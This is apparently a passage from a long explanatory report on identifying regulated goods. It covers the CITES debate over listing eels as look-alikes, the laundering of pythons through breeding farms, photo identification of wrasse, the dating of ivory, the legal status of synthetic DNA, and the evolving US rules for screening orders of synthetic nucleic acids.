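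Supporters argued mainly that the proposal would help enforcement. The EU said that traffickers were evading controls by mixing listed eels with unlisted ones or mislabelling them. If every eel needed a permit, an officer could stop a shipment without papers as soon as she recognised the contents as eels. The Sustainable Eel Group added that exporting governments would have to check the eels' legal origin before they left, so importers would not need a laboratory test.

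The supporters also argued that the unlisted eels needed protection in their own right. The EU told delegates that American and Japanese eels had declined by more than 50% over three generations, according to AgNavigator's *‘Not supported by science’*. Restricting trade in one species can push buyers towards the others, including tropical eels in countries with little capacity to police the catch. The EU said an Appendix II listing would not ban the trade.

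As with sharks, listing the whole genus would not by itself stop an exporter from shipping one species under a permit for another. But the permits would record quantities, so investigators could notice if a country exported more American eels than its fishermen caught. This works only if governments issue and report permits properly, which most countries exporting fins to Hong Kong apparently did not do for listed sharks.

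Japan led the opposition. Its delegate said the proposal no longer had a basis, because both FAO and the CITES secretariat had found that American and Japanese eels did not meet the criteria for population decline. The Sustainable Eel Group's *Proposal 35* criticises FAO's methods and says the secretariat recommended adopting the proposal. Both accounts of the secretariat's advice can be true if the secretariat rejected the evidence of decline but accepted that the species look alike.

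Japan's point about decline does not answer the look-alike argument, because a look-alike only has to resemble a listed species, such as the European eel. The United Kingdom acknowledged debate about population trends but said that the difficulty of identifying glass eels, particularly in mixed shipments, was enough to meet the look-alike criterion.

Opponents had a better argument about who would have to do the work. A genus listing would require countries with lawful fisheries to assess their stocks and issue permits, partly to help Europe control its own smuggling. Japan said the EU should deal with "their own problem" and warned that the extra work would take resources from species in greater danger. African governments objected jointly to a "blanket listing". Japan, China and South Korea were concerned about paperwork for exporters and about data being more available in some regions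 than others, according to the Sustainable Eel Group's *CITES Proposal 35 Rejected, Resolution 87 Approved*, while the United States, Canada and Australia preferred to keep existing regional management for the time being.

The United States also pointed to the Dominican Republic's listing of the American eel on Appendix III, which lets a country ask others to help control trade in a species it regulates at home. The listing gives customs officers some paperwork to check for American eels, but its controls are weaker than those of Appendix II and don't cover the Japanese eel.

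Finally, opponents said officers could tell the species apart. Japan said identifying juvenile eels was customary there. China said quick tests were already on sale and governments had caught and prosecuted smugglers of European eels under the existing listing. But a case like the one in Paris is weak evidence for either side. Officers there didn't have to identify European eels in a mixed shipment, so the case doesn't show that they can. Nor does it show that traffickers mix species, since the couriers just packed the eels in their luggage.

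### What a 20-minute test can settle

Japan, China and South Korea all cited a South Korean kit that can identify eel species on site within 20 minutes. If the kit works well, it considerably weakens the case for listing the whole genus, because the look-alike criterion depends on whether enforcement officers can tell the species apart.

Speed alone does not establish this. AgNavigator's account of the debate gives the kit's 20-minute test time but not its sensitivity or specificity, the species it covers, or whether it works on cooked fillets as well as live eels. DNA methods can work on prepared food. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that one laboratory at the conference said it had identified eel sushi from a Samarkand restaurant or shop as American eel, but that was a single sample, and the laboratory may not have used this kit.

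Even a perfect test identifies only the eels that an officer samples. If a share *p* of a large shipment is European eel and she tests *n* eels at random, her chance of finding at least one is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.*

The table shows how many eels she would have to test for a 95% chance of catching a mixed shipment, assuming the kit makes no errors.

| Share of European eels in the shipment | Eels to test |
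|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A fully mislabelled shipment needs only one test, and a heavily mixed one needs a few. If only 1% of the eels are European, running 299 tests one after another would take about 100 hours. Officers could run tests in parallel, or pool tissue from several eels in one tube if the kit can detect a little European DNA among the rest. They would also have to sample from many bags, since a smuggler could put all the European eels in one.

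False alarms become a problem as the number of tests grows. With a specificity of 99%, 299 tests on an entirely lawful shipment would produce about three false alarms on average, with a 95% chance of at least one. An officer would therefore need to confirm a positive result before holding live fish that may die during the delay.

But mixing in a small share of illegal eels is also an inefficient way to smuggle. To hide the 91 kg from the Paris case at a concentration of 1%, a trafficker would need about nine tonnes of lawful glass eels. At 10% he would need only about 820 kg, but an officer with a perfect kit would have a 95% chance of catching him by testing 29 eels. A reliable kit could therefore make large-scale mixing risky even if it missed small amounts, so the opponents' argument is stronger on this point than it first appears.

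The kit would be most useful at transit airports and at ports near the farms, where several species arrive, but officers there might not have it. South Korea has invested in developing kits, but some delegates in Samarkand worried that the technology was too new and that developing countries would have trouble getting it. Governments would also have to use it routinely, even on shipments whose papers appear to be in order. And identifying an eel as American doesn't establish whether it was caught legally, which a permit system is meant to do.

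### The eel resolution and work in 2026

After rejecting the listing, the parties adopted a resolution on eels, Conf. 20.3, which urges countries with illegal eel fishing or trade to strengthen their controls. China, with Russian support, objected that the resolution covered species CITES does not list. Japan wanted it to recognise the development of rapid DNA tests. The Sustainable Eel Group says the parties rejected Japan's more substantial changes, so the recommendations on enforcement and reporting extend beyond the European eel.

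Such a resolution is advisory and does not require permits for the unlisted species. Much of the follow-up is information gathering. CITES's *Eels (Anguilla spp.)* (2025) instructs the secretariat to ask governments how they are implementing the resolution and what they know about illegal trade. According to the Sustainable Eel Group's *Resolution 87*, the treaty's Animals Committee is also to review identification methods, including rapid tests, and decide which suit routine inspections. That review could provide the error rates that the debate lacked.

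The CITES Animals Committee met in Geneva from 13 to 17 July 2026. Stroud (2026), who attended for the campaign group Born Free USA, describes the meeting in *Sweating for Wildlife at the 34th Meeting of the CITES Animals Committee*. The committee set up a working group on eels that will continue until the committee meets again in 2027, according to the Sustainable Eel Group's *Promising signals at CITES meeting on the Anguilla genus*.

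In the Geneva discussions, the secretariat also noted that it is hard to distinguish wild European eels from farmed ones, or from those that governments intend for restocking rivers. Species tests cannot solve this problem. Every farmed eel began life in the wild, so officers need records of where it was caught and how it reached the farm. The resolution encourages governments to report trade by species and life stage and to improve their customs codes.

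Delegates also discussed what to do with seized live eels. Releasing them may help a depleted population, but it can spread parasites and disease, and officials may not know which waters the eels came from. The committee concluded that governments need better guidance.

### The dispute over the look-alike clause

The disagreement about the kit is partly about how to read the look-alike criterion. The wording leaves it unclear whether two species still qualify if officers cannot tell them apart by eye but could with a kit, which leaves room to argue about equipment, training and cost.

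In document 102, the United Kingdom had asked the conference to examine how governments interpret the criterion. It wanted the secretariat to commission a study. Canada, South Korea and Australia supported the British text, while the EU, the United States and Panama opposed it. The EU was willing to ask governments for their interpretations and compile the answers, but did not want an additional study.

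The committee voted on both versions on 26 November, the day before the eel vote. The EU's version failed by 59 votes to 63, with 6 abstentions. The British version, which Colombia and others had amended to call for an "assessment" instead of a "study", got 79 votes to 40, with 10 abstentions. That was 66.4% of the votes cast, just short of the two-thirds it needed, and it would have passed if one country had switched its vote from no to yes. On 4 December, Eswatini, Solomon Islands and others tried to reopen the debate and lost by 27 votes to 98, with 17 abstentions.

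Interest groups divided more clearly than governments did. The International Coalition of Fisheries Associations opposed the eel listing and wanted clear guidance on look-alikes, according to Perishable News' *Global Fishing Industry Urges CITES Parties to Reject 3 Species Proposals* (2025). The *CoP20 Voting Guide* (2025) from FACE, a European hunting federation, also recommended supporting document 102. The Center for Biological Diversity, an American conservation group, supported the eel listing and opposed the document.

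According to the Sustainable Eel Group, one side worried about how look-alike listings affect trade, while the other was determined to keep a tool it considers essential where officers cannot tell species apart by eye. A stricter reading of the criterion could spare abundant species from permits, but it could also make listings like that of the requiem sharks harder to pass. The two votes were separate questions, since the United Kingdom thought eels met the criterion and still wanted a review. After losing, it promised to prepare two case studies for the treaty's Standing Committee.

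The same conference decided two other look-alike cases. Gabon proposed removing several central African populations of padauk, a timber tree, from Appendix II, partly because identification technology had improved. Opponents, including the EU and the United Kingdom, replied that the technology was not accessible enough, and the proposal failed, with 51 votes for, 57 against and 20 abstentions. Bolivia proposed listing the rose hair tarantula together with 14 look-alike species, but the vote of 72 to 54 fell short of the two-thirds required. The parties then listed the rose hair tarantula alone, so inspectors now have to tell it apart from the other 14 species.

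## Animals and ivory whose legal status depends on origin or age

Many wildlife rules depend on an item's history, so an officer can be certain of the species and still not know whether the item is legal. A species test cannot show, for example, whether a fisherman caught an eel legally. A green python that hatched on a farm may be lawful, while one that a collector took from a forest is contraband. Two otherwise identical ivory carvings may differ in legal status because the elephants died in different years.

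CITES handles origin with one-letter source codes, which the exporting country's authority enters on the permit. The American rules that implement the treaty, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *What is prohibited?* (2007), include these codes for animals:

| Code | Origin |
|---|---|
| W | Taken from the wild, or born in captivity from a wild-collected egg or a mating in the wild |
| R | Ranched: taken from the wild as an egg or juvenile and reared in captivity |
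| C | Bred in captivity (for Appendix I species, only for noncommercial purposes) |
| D | Appendix I animal bred for sale at an operation registered with CITES |
| F | Born in captivity, but without meeting the conditions for C or D |
| O | Acquired before CITES applied to the species |

To use code C, a breeder needs methods shown to be capable of producing a second generation in captivity (Waller and Lichtschein, 2015, *Green python Morelia viridis*). Importing countries then accept a captive-breeding certificate in place of the usual permit, so no authority has to find that the trade does not harm the wild population. The boundaries between codes are not fully settled. A CITES working group has discussed using F for the young of females that were already pregnant when caught, but American rules class these young as W. In December 2025 the parties called for a review of the rules on animals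 and plants that do not come from the wild, if the secretariat can find the money.

### Pythons laundered through breeding farms

The green python lives in New Guinea, some nearby islands and northern Australia, and collectors prize it as a pet. Indonesia protects its wild green pythons and allows exports only of captive-bred ones. An exporter with a wild snake therefore has a strong reason to claim it was bred on a farm.

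Between August 2009 and April 2011, Lyons and Natusch surveyed wildlife traders in the Indonesian provinces of Maluku, West Papua and Papua, making 94 visits to 13 traders. In *Wildlife laundering through breeding farms* (2011), they report recording 4,227 wild-caught green pythons and tracing snakes from the point of capture to breeding farms in Jakarta, which export them as captive-bred. They used the traders' estimates of how many snakes they collected each month to calculate a harvest of at least 5,337 a year. They concluded that at least 80% of the green pythons Indonesia exports are illegally wild-caught.

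The laundering is well documented, but the 80% is an extrapolation. In Waller and Lichtschein's breakdown, a single trader on Biak Island accounts for 3,831 of the recorded snakes. The other four areas supply 2,496 of the estimated annual harvest, but the researchers saw only 398 snakes there, so nearly half of the annual estimate is based largely on what traders told them. The estimate is also higher than the roughly 4,000 green pythons that enter international trade each year according to import data. Deaths before export, sales within Indonesia or overestimation could each explain the difference.

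Visits to the farms support the main finding. In 2006 the biologist Mark Auliya surveyed 11 registered reptile farms in Indonesia and found only one that could plausibly be doing anything other than laundering, according to The Independent's *Python in the pet shop*. *Wildlife trade from ASEAN to EU*, by the wildlife trade monitoring organisation TRAFFIC, drew on visits to all the registered facilities and found no sign of breeding in commercial quantities for most species and most companies.

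Inspectors can learn more about whether snakes were bred in captivity by examining the farm than by examining the snakes. A captive green python lays about one clutch of 10 to 30 eggs a year. A farm that breeds 1,000 young snakes a year for export must have at least 34 breeding females, and as many as 100 if the clutches are small, plus incubators and food for the hatchlings. If an inspector finds only six females, the farm's export papers are false, even if she cannot tell which snakes are wild.

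Lyons and Natusch also proposed a check on each animal. They examined 139 eggshells from five python species and found that green python shells are distinctive, so regulators could require a farm to hand over one shell for every snake it exports. Pernetta (2012) objected in *Effective and sustainable farming of green pythons* that a farm could catch pregnant wild females and submit the shells of their eggs. This could do more damage than the existing trade, because collectors would start targeting the females that sustain the population.

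Pernetta preferred DNA parentage tests, which compare each young snake with the farm's registered breeding stock, and called them "foolproof". They would detect his own example, a clutch conceived in the forest, because the father would not be among the farm's males. But a farm could catch wild adults and register them as captive-bred parents. The tests would then correctly match the young to those parents without revealing that the parents were wild-caught.

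In 2015 Waller and Lichtschein reported that no available technique could distinguish wild green pythons from captive-bred ones. They suggested developing one based on stable isotopes, variants of chemical elements whose proportions in an animal's body reflect its diet. Even if this works, a wild snake that eats farm mice for long enough should develop isotope proportions similar to those of a captive-bred one.

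The researchers' preferred solution was for Indonesia to allow a limited wild harvest of green pythons, restricted to certain sizes, so that enforcement would depend less on telling wild-caught snakes from captive-bred ones. Officers could check the size limits by measuring the snakes. The species is widespread and not threatened, although collecting has harmed some island populations. Some traders would probably still lie about origin, because hobbyists prefer captive-bred animals, which tend to be healthier. According to passages of the study quoted in Mongabay's *Snake laundering rampant in the Indonesian reptile export market* (2011), breeding was no cheaper than laundering, so honest farms were at a disadvantage.

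### Identifying individual fish in Hong Kong

The humphead wrasse, the reef fish that American importers sometimes fail to declare, is a luxury food. The centre of the trade is Hong Kong, where a single fish has sold for as much as $850. Officers can easily recognise the species in a restaurant tank, but they have much more trouble telling whether a particular fish entered the city legally.

Besides import permits, Hong Kong requires a shop to hold a possession licence, which caps the number of live wild wrasse on the premises at any one time. Suppose a shop has a licence for ten fish and legally imports ten. It sells three without recording the sales and replaces them with three smuggled fish. An officer who counts the fish finds ten, as the licence allows. A licence lasts five years, but a fish is usually sold or dead within a month. If the shop replaced all its fish with smuggled ones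 every month, the licence could cover about 600 fish, of which only the first ten were legal.

*Leveraging artificial intelligence for photo identification to aid CITES enforcement* (Hau, Ngan and Sadovy de Mitcheson, 2025) presents a phone app developed to close this loophole. Humphead wrasse have complex patterns of lines on their faces, which differ between individuals and stay stable for years. An officer photographs the fish in a shop on each visit. If the app finds a fish that was not there before, the shop should have papers to account for it.

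The app first locates the face in the photograph and crops the image. A neural network then converts the face into a list of 128 numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The researchers trained the network on sets of three photographs, two of the same fish and one of a different fish, so that

*distance between photos of the same fish + 0.2 ≤ distance between photos of different fish.*

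The network therefore learns to compare faces in general and can handle fish that were not in its training data. This suits a trade in which every shipment brings new individuals. The app ranks the stored photographs from the same shop by similarity to the new photograph, and the officer makes the final judgement by eye.

The researchers trained this comparison network on 186 photographs of 91 fish. They tested it on 90 left-side photographs of 40 fish, and then on the 74 good-quality photographs.

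| Position of the correct fish in the ranking | Good photographs | All photographs |
|---|---|---|
| First | 79.7% | 40% |
| In the top three | 95.9% | 67.5% |
| In the top five | 100% | 72.5% |

Reflections and water droplets on the tank caused at least part of the gap. The columns also may not be strictly comparable, because the percentages suggest that the researchers counted one comparison per photograph in the first column but one per fish in the second.

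More seriously, every test fish had a matching photograph in the database. To catch laundering, an officer has to recognise that a fish has no match, but the app will always rank some photograph first. The test did not measure how often a smuggled fish would resemble a legal one closely enough to pass. One of the three researchers was also a director of the company that helped develop the system, so an independent trial would be valuable.

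The trade is small, though, which makes identification easier. Fewer than 15 businesses regularly sell the fish, and only five shipments arrived in 2023 and 2024, each with 468 to 484 fish, or roughly 2,400 in total. Officials could photograph every fish on arrival. If a shop still had wrasse on sale more than a month after the last legal import, an officer could compare them with the import photographs and ask for papers for any that didn't match.

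In early trials, some shop owners refused to allow photographs. The government also has few staff for wildlife inspections. Most of the fish arrive on live-fish carrier vessels that do not have to report their movements, so smugglers can land fish unseen. Inspectors also cannot tell from a fish's face whether it was wild or ranched, and different rules apply to each.

Physical tags would be easier to read, but attaching them can injure the fish and make it less attractive to diners. A dishonest trader can also move an external tag from one fish to another.

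### Dating ivory

Whether ivory is legal to trade often depends on when the elephant died or when the object was made. African elephants first came under CITES on 26 February 1976, and the treaty has banned most international commercial trade in their ivory since 1990. Ivory acquired before the treaty applied faces looser rules, and many national laws also exempt antiques, but a carver can make new ivory look old with tea or smoke.

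Radiocarbon dating can expose some of these fakes. Elephants take in carbon from plants, and a tiny part of it is radioactive carbon-14, which decays after the tissue forms. The fraction left after *t* years is

*2^(−t/5730).*

Only about 0.6% of carbon-14 decays in 50 years, which is too little to date recent ivory precisely, given measurement error and natural variation in the atmosphere. But nuclear weapons tests in the 1950s and early 1960s almost doubled the carbon-14 in the air. The level peaked in the mid-1960s and then fell. A laboratory can match a sample to this curve and often date its growth to within a year or two.

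Most levels on the curve occur twice, once as it rises and once as it falls, so an analyst may need a second sample from another growth layer to choose between two dates. The test also dates when the sampled ivory grew, which can be decades before the elephant died, because tusks grow from the base and the oldest ivory is at the tip. If poachers killed a 40-year-old elephant in 2000, a carving from the tip could date to the 1960s and appear to predate CITES.

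The method is also becoming less useful for new ivory. Fossil fuels contain no carbon-14, and burning them has helped bring the atmospheric level back to roughly where it was before the tests. A single sample from a recently killed elephant may therefore give the same reading as ivory from before 1955. Testing the older layers of a whole tusk, which contain more carbon-14, would show the difference, but a small carving may not include those layers.

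Laboratories typically charge several hundred dollars a sample and have to cut or drill into the object. This is reasonable for a large seizure or a valuable antique, but many ivory trinkets are worth less than the test costs. The result also may not settle whether the object is legal. Britain's Ivory Act 2018, for example, exempts some objects made before 1947 and others made before 1918. Carbon from the bomb tests would disprove a claim to either exemption, but its absence would not show whether an object was made in 1910 or 1930.

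Some laws therefore require the owner to prove the age. Under the US Endangered Species Act, anyone who claims an exemption, such as the one for antiques at least 100 years old, must prove that it applies. CustomsMobile reproduces a similar rule for American residents who travel with carved African ivory. They can bring it home without a CITES document only if they have records showing that it predates the treaty and that they registered it before leaving. The officer can then refuse an item with no papers without having to date it. But this turns some misses into false alarms, since a family may have lost the receipt for an old brooch, and it still misses new ivory if a forger supplies a receipt.

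Other governments have banned nearly all sales. China closed its domestic ivory market at the end of 2017, and Hong Kong followed at the end of 2021, with an exception for antiques from before July 1925. Under a near-total ban, an officer mostly has to recognise elephant ivory, although mammoth ivory looks similar and remains legal in many countries. Such bans hurt people who hold legal stocks. At the 2025 CITES conference, Namibia proposed allowing trade in its registered stocks of raw ivory, and the parties rejected the proposal by secret ballot, according to Down To Earth's *CITES CoP20*. A register can identify a numbered tusk, but the number is lost when a carver cuts the tusk into beads.

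### Recording origin at the time

For pythons, wrasse and ivory, someone has to record an item's history as it happens and link the record to the item, because a later test may not reveal that history. American rules require a CITES permit to list any tag, ring, microchip or serial number on the specimen, and officers may ask the importer to bring a microchip reader. Each Appendix I animal from a registered commercial breeder must have a mark that the permit describes. A re-export certificate must normally give the country of origin and the number of the original export permit, so that an officer can trace the earlier records. Serial numbers could also link AI chips to records of their history.

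The first entry is the weakest point in such a system. If a farm implants a microchip in a wild python and registers it as captive-bred, every later scan will confirm the false record. An independent official should therefore make or check the first entry while the origin can still be observed, such as when a snake hatches or a permitted shipment of imported wrasse is unloaded. This takes far more staff time than checking paperwork at the border, and it comes too late for goods already in circulation. Governments can register old ivory, for example, but they have to rely on whatever evidence its owners have kept.

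### DNA and other products of biotechnology

The legal status of DNA can also depend on its origin, which may be hard to detect. American rules treat DNA extracted directly from the blood or tissue of a listed animal as a CITES specimen. They exempt synthetic DNA that contains no part of the original template, the natural DNA from which a laboratory made the copy. Two tubes with the same genetic sequence can therefore have different legal status.

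An analyst can often recognise a raw extract because it contains long pieces of the animal's whole genome, while a copied sample may contain only one short stretch. Proving that none of the original DNA remains among billions of copies is much harder. An officer would probably rely on the laboratory's records, as regulators may have to do for gene-edited plants whose DNA could also have arisen naturally.

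Governments within CITES have not agreed on a detailed approach to products made through biotechnology. Only seven members replied when the secretariat asked how they handled such products, according to the CITES working group report *Specimens produced through biotechnology* (2022). They regulated products such as primate cell lines, but not fully synthetic musk. Germany decided case by case, considering whether any of the source organism's DNA remained, whether the product was completely synthetic, and whether the label or papers mentioned material from a protected species. China and Slovakia said the information came mainly from the applicant.

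The working group discussed two ways to amend the resolution on "readily recognizable" parts. The United States proposed, and China revised, a text that would cover biotechnology products if they met the existing test, which depends on labels, documents and other circumstances. Conservation and legal groups wanted to cover any product that contained a listed species' DNA, and any product without DNA that a laboratory test traced to a listed species. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Germany opposed this broader proposal. It would have covered unlabelled goods that the other text might miss, but officers would have needed laboratory tests to apply it.

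The treaty's Standing Committee sent the first version to the 2022 conference in a second CITES paper with the same title. The paper also listed questions for further work, including how to stop traders from getting valid permits for illegal wild goods by passing them off as synthetic. This would resemble the python fraud, in which wild snakes were passed off as farmed. The committee was also to consider whether synthetic products need a mark that links them to their documents, whether they need a new source code, and whether regulation is necessary yet, since the current trade consists mainly of cell lines, a few extracts and artificially propagated plants.

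CITES's *Specimens produced through biotechnology* (2025) records that on 5 December 2025 the parties again instructed the Animals and Plants Committees to provide scientific advice on the subject.

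## Orders for synthetic DNA

A company that makes DNA to order receives a customer's details and a text file of the letters A, C, G and T, which stand for the four chemical units, called nucleotides, that make up DNA. The company builds the molecule and posts it. Most orders are for ordinary laboratory work, but some sequences could help a buyer produce a dangerous virus, bacterium or toxin. In 2002, scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without starting from a natural virus.

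The text file is much easier to inspect than the finished product, because tubes of DNA look alike. American border officers can seize suspicious biological samples but have no standard protocols for identifying them, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*. Governments therefore ask the supplier to check the order before making anything.

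Checking files also avoids the main weakness of port inspections, where officers open only a small share of the boxes, because software can read every order. If a supplier screens every order, the share of dangerous ones it catches depends on how well its software and staff recognise them, so accuracy matters far more than it does at a port.

### From order to shipment

*Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), from the US health department (HHS), advises suppliers to start by confirming who the customer is. (Nucleic acids include DNA and its close relative RNA.) Software then compares the order with databases of known sequences. It divides the order into overlapping windows, traditionally 200 letters long, so a 1,000-letter order contains 801. It also translates the letters into amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Cells read DNA three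 letters at a time, so the software tries three starting points on each of the two strands, giving six readings.

Under the best-match rule, the software looks for the known sequence most similar to each window. Suppose a window is 97% identical to a sequence from a bacterium on a government control list and 92% identical to one from an unlisted relative. The software flags the order because the listed bacterium is the closer match. The definition excludes sequences that also occur in an unregulated organism, because dangerous and harmless bacteria share many genes for basic cell functions.

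A flagged order may be legal, because researchers who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests have good reasons to buy DNA from dangerous organisms. A staff member examines the match and, if it is real, asks the customer for evidence of a legitimate use. This may include a research plan, internal approval of the work, past publications, the name of a biosafety officer, or registration with the federal programme that controls dangerous pathogens. If doubts remain, the supplier should refuse the order and contact the FBI. It should also keep a record of the customer, the sequence and the shipment.

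The check therefore covers two regulated properties. Software estimates where a sequence comes from, and a person judges the customer's purpose, which no analysis of the sequence can reveal.

Human review is the expensive part of screening DNA orders. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes a 2009 dispute over it. A group of mostly German suppliers had drafted a code under which experts would examine the closest match to each order in GenBank, the public database of DNA sequences. Two of the largest manufacturers proposed replacing human analysis with an automatic comparison against a fixed list of worrying sequences. This was faster and cheaper but less comprehensive, and they withdrew the proposal within months after criticism. DNA prices were falling at the time, so each order brought in less money to pay for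 expert review.

### Why the lists name organisms

Two American lists determine most of what suppliers look for. The select agent list names pathogens and toxins that the government considers a severe threat to people, animals or crops, and it restricts who may possess them. The Commerce Control List covers exports. The government made these lists to prevent harm, but they name organisms and toxins because a laboratory or supplier can check a name.

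An organism's name indicates only roughly how dangerous its genes are. Most genes in a deadly bacterium do routine work, such as processing nutrients, and a short piece of one is harmless. The lists also leave out some organisms that can cause disease. HHS acknowledged in 2023 that unregulated pathogens and new kinds of sequence could also pose significant risks.

A legal definition based on similarity can also cover too much. In 2004, Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission and defined the virus to include anything with more than 85% of its gene sequence. According to Epstein and colleagues, this arguably covered vaccinia, the related virus used as the smallpox vaccine. Suppliers worried that filling an ordinary order could make them accessories to a crime with a minimum sentence of 25 years. In 2006, a federal advisory board recommended repealing the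 provision and asked for experts to explore rules based on what a sequence does instead of which organism it comes from.

The US government asked the National Research Council what scientific advances would be needed to replace the select agent list with a system that predicts dangerous properties from a DNA sequence. In *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010), the council's committee concluded that such predictions were not feasible and would not be in the near future.

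One reason was biological. A gene's sequence determines the order of amino acids in a protein, but a regulator would have to predict how the protein folds, what it does in a cell, how it interacts with many other proteins, and what the organism does to its host. Errors at any stage carry over to the next. The organism's effect also depends on the host, since a microbe that kills one species may not harm another.

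The other reason would remain even if biologists solved all of this, because the government lists an organism partly for facts that are not in its DNA, such as whether a vaccine exists and whether anyone has used the organism as a weapon. Some of these facts change while the organism stays the same.

The committee proposed a more modest use for sequences: deciding whether a piece of DNA belongs to an organism already on the list. Scientists would collect genomes of each listed agent and its close relatives, then define the range of sequences that counts as the agent. A supplier could then check whether a new sequence fell within that range, without having to judge its danger. The committee also outlined a "yellow flag" system, a database of sequences associated with harm. A match would prompt caution and further questions but would not trigger the legal restrictions that apply to select agents.

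Much of this judgement still holds, although the biology has advanced. Software can now predict the structure of many proteins from their sequence, and AI can help design whole genomes. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a study from Stanford and the Arc Institute, published in August 2026, in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. Researchers can quickly test whether a virus infects bacteria in a dish, but they have no comparable way to check predictions about human disease for every sequence customers order.

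The 2023 guidance recommends that suppliers treat sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity as sequences of concern, even if they come from an unlisted organism. The evidence should be a published experiment or, if none exists, similarity to a sequence with a verified function. This approach resembles the committee's yellow flag more than the prediction system the committee rejected, because it still depends on comparison with known examples.

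In October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that screening software failed to recognise some protein sequences that AI had redesigned, but the researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous. Screening companies released fixes before the paper appeared, according to Hindustan Times.

Rules based on harm are easier to apply where the reviewer knows more. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research*, a July 2026 federal policy on high-risk research moves from a list of pathogens to a list of outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible. A university committee applying the policy can read the research proposal and question the scientists before work begins, while a DNA supplier has only a text file to judge from and a customer who wants the order filled quickly.

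### How the American rules changed

The first federal guidance, in 2010, covered only double-stranded DNA, and only stretches of at least 200 base pairs (pairs of matching letters on the two strands). Later rules extended screening to RNA and single-stranded DNA, shortened the minimum length to 50 nucleotides and widened the definition of a dangerous sequence.

| Document | Minimum length | What suppliers should flag | Legal force |
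|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 guidance | 200 base pairs | Sequences unique to listed agents | Voluntary |
| 2023 guidance | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 within three years | Best matches to listed agents and, when practical, other sequences known to contribute to harm | Voluntary |
| 2024 framework | 200 nucleotides from April 2025, 50 from October 2026 | Best matches to listed agents, with the wider definition due in October 2026 | Condition of federal research funding |
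| 2026 policy | 50 nucleotides | Sequences identified by a federal list and algorithm | Condition of federal research funding, fully in force from October 2027 |

The 2024 framework, issued by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, regulated suppliers indirectly by requiring scientists with federal money to buy only from those that followed the rules. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives planned start dates of 26 April 2025 for the basic requirements and 13 October 2026 for the shorter length and wider definition.

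On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The office missed the deadline by 15 months. Accounts of the old framework's status in the meantime differ. Epstein and colleagues write that the order revoked its requirements and left it unclear what would follow. In *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, Ram (2026) treated the wider definition as due to take effect on 13 October 2026, and noted that the government had not issued its promised guidance on applying it. If Ram was right, that definition applied for only about three weeks.

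On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must send every order of 50 nucleotides or more through a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

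The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. A machine may run only jobs that a verified screening service has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The check takes place when the DNA is made because no supplier sees the individual order.

NIST will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm that identifies them. This gives suppliers a common test, which the earlier definitions did not provide. *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* argues that a phrase such as "virulence factor" is too theoretical, because a definition has to lead different organisations to equivalent decisions. Organisations that use the same algorithm should reach equivalent decisions, but they will also make the same mistakes when it is wrong.

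Under the policy, NIST's work depends on available funding. Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer, calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress but says NIST must do a great deal in a short time without assured funding (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*).

Researchers who break the rules can immediately lose their federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution. But the policy does not bind laboratories, companies or individuals without federal funding. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25% of US human-pathogen research has no federal funding. Suppliers that serve customers with and without federal funding may choose to screen them all, though the policy does not require it.

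### Pending bills and rules abroad

Congress could extend the duty to all suppliers. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), introduced by Senator Tom Cotton in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen orders and customers. It would apply to anyone selling to American customers and provide for audits and adversarial tests, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. H.R. 10197, a House bill on the security of DNA synthesis, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee after being introduced on 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in 2027, after the new Congress convenes. Sponsors would have to reintroduce them, because unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends.

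California is considering its own bill, AB 1864. Jason Gammack, an executive at a DNA supplier, supports mandatory screening but would prefer a national law because he thinks differing state rules would be hard to administer (Gammack, *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*).

The United Kingdom published screening guidance in October 2024 but did not make compliance mandatory. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require suppliers across the EU to screen for dangerous sequences and check that customers have a legitimate need for them. The European Parliament and the member states must agree on the text before it can become law.

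American rules may influence foreign suppliers before their own governments act, because they want American customers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects this commercial pressure to spread screening more readily than diplomacy would. The pressure will be weaker on suppliers that sell mainly at home. China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which recommends adding screening to the agenda for US-China talks.

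### How often screening tools are wrong

NIST has tested whether different screening tools give the same results. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which used 999 DNA fragments, each 200 letters long. Of these, 499 came from disease-related genes of regulated bacteria and viruses. The other 500 came from bacteria not known to cause disease and from viruses that infect bacteria. NIST removed the labels and had six tools classify the fragments. Four developers ran their own tools, and NIST ran the other two.

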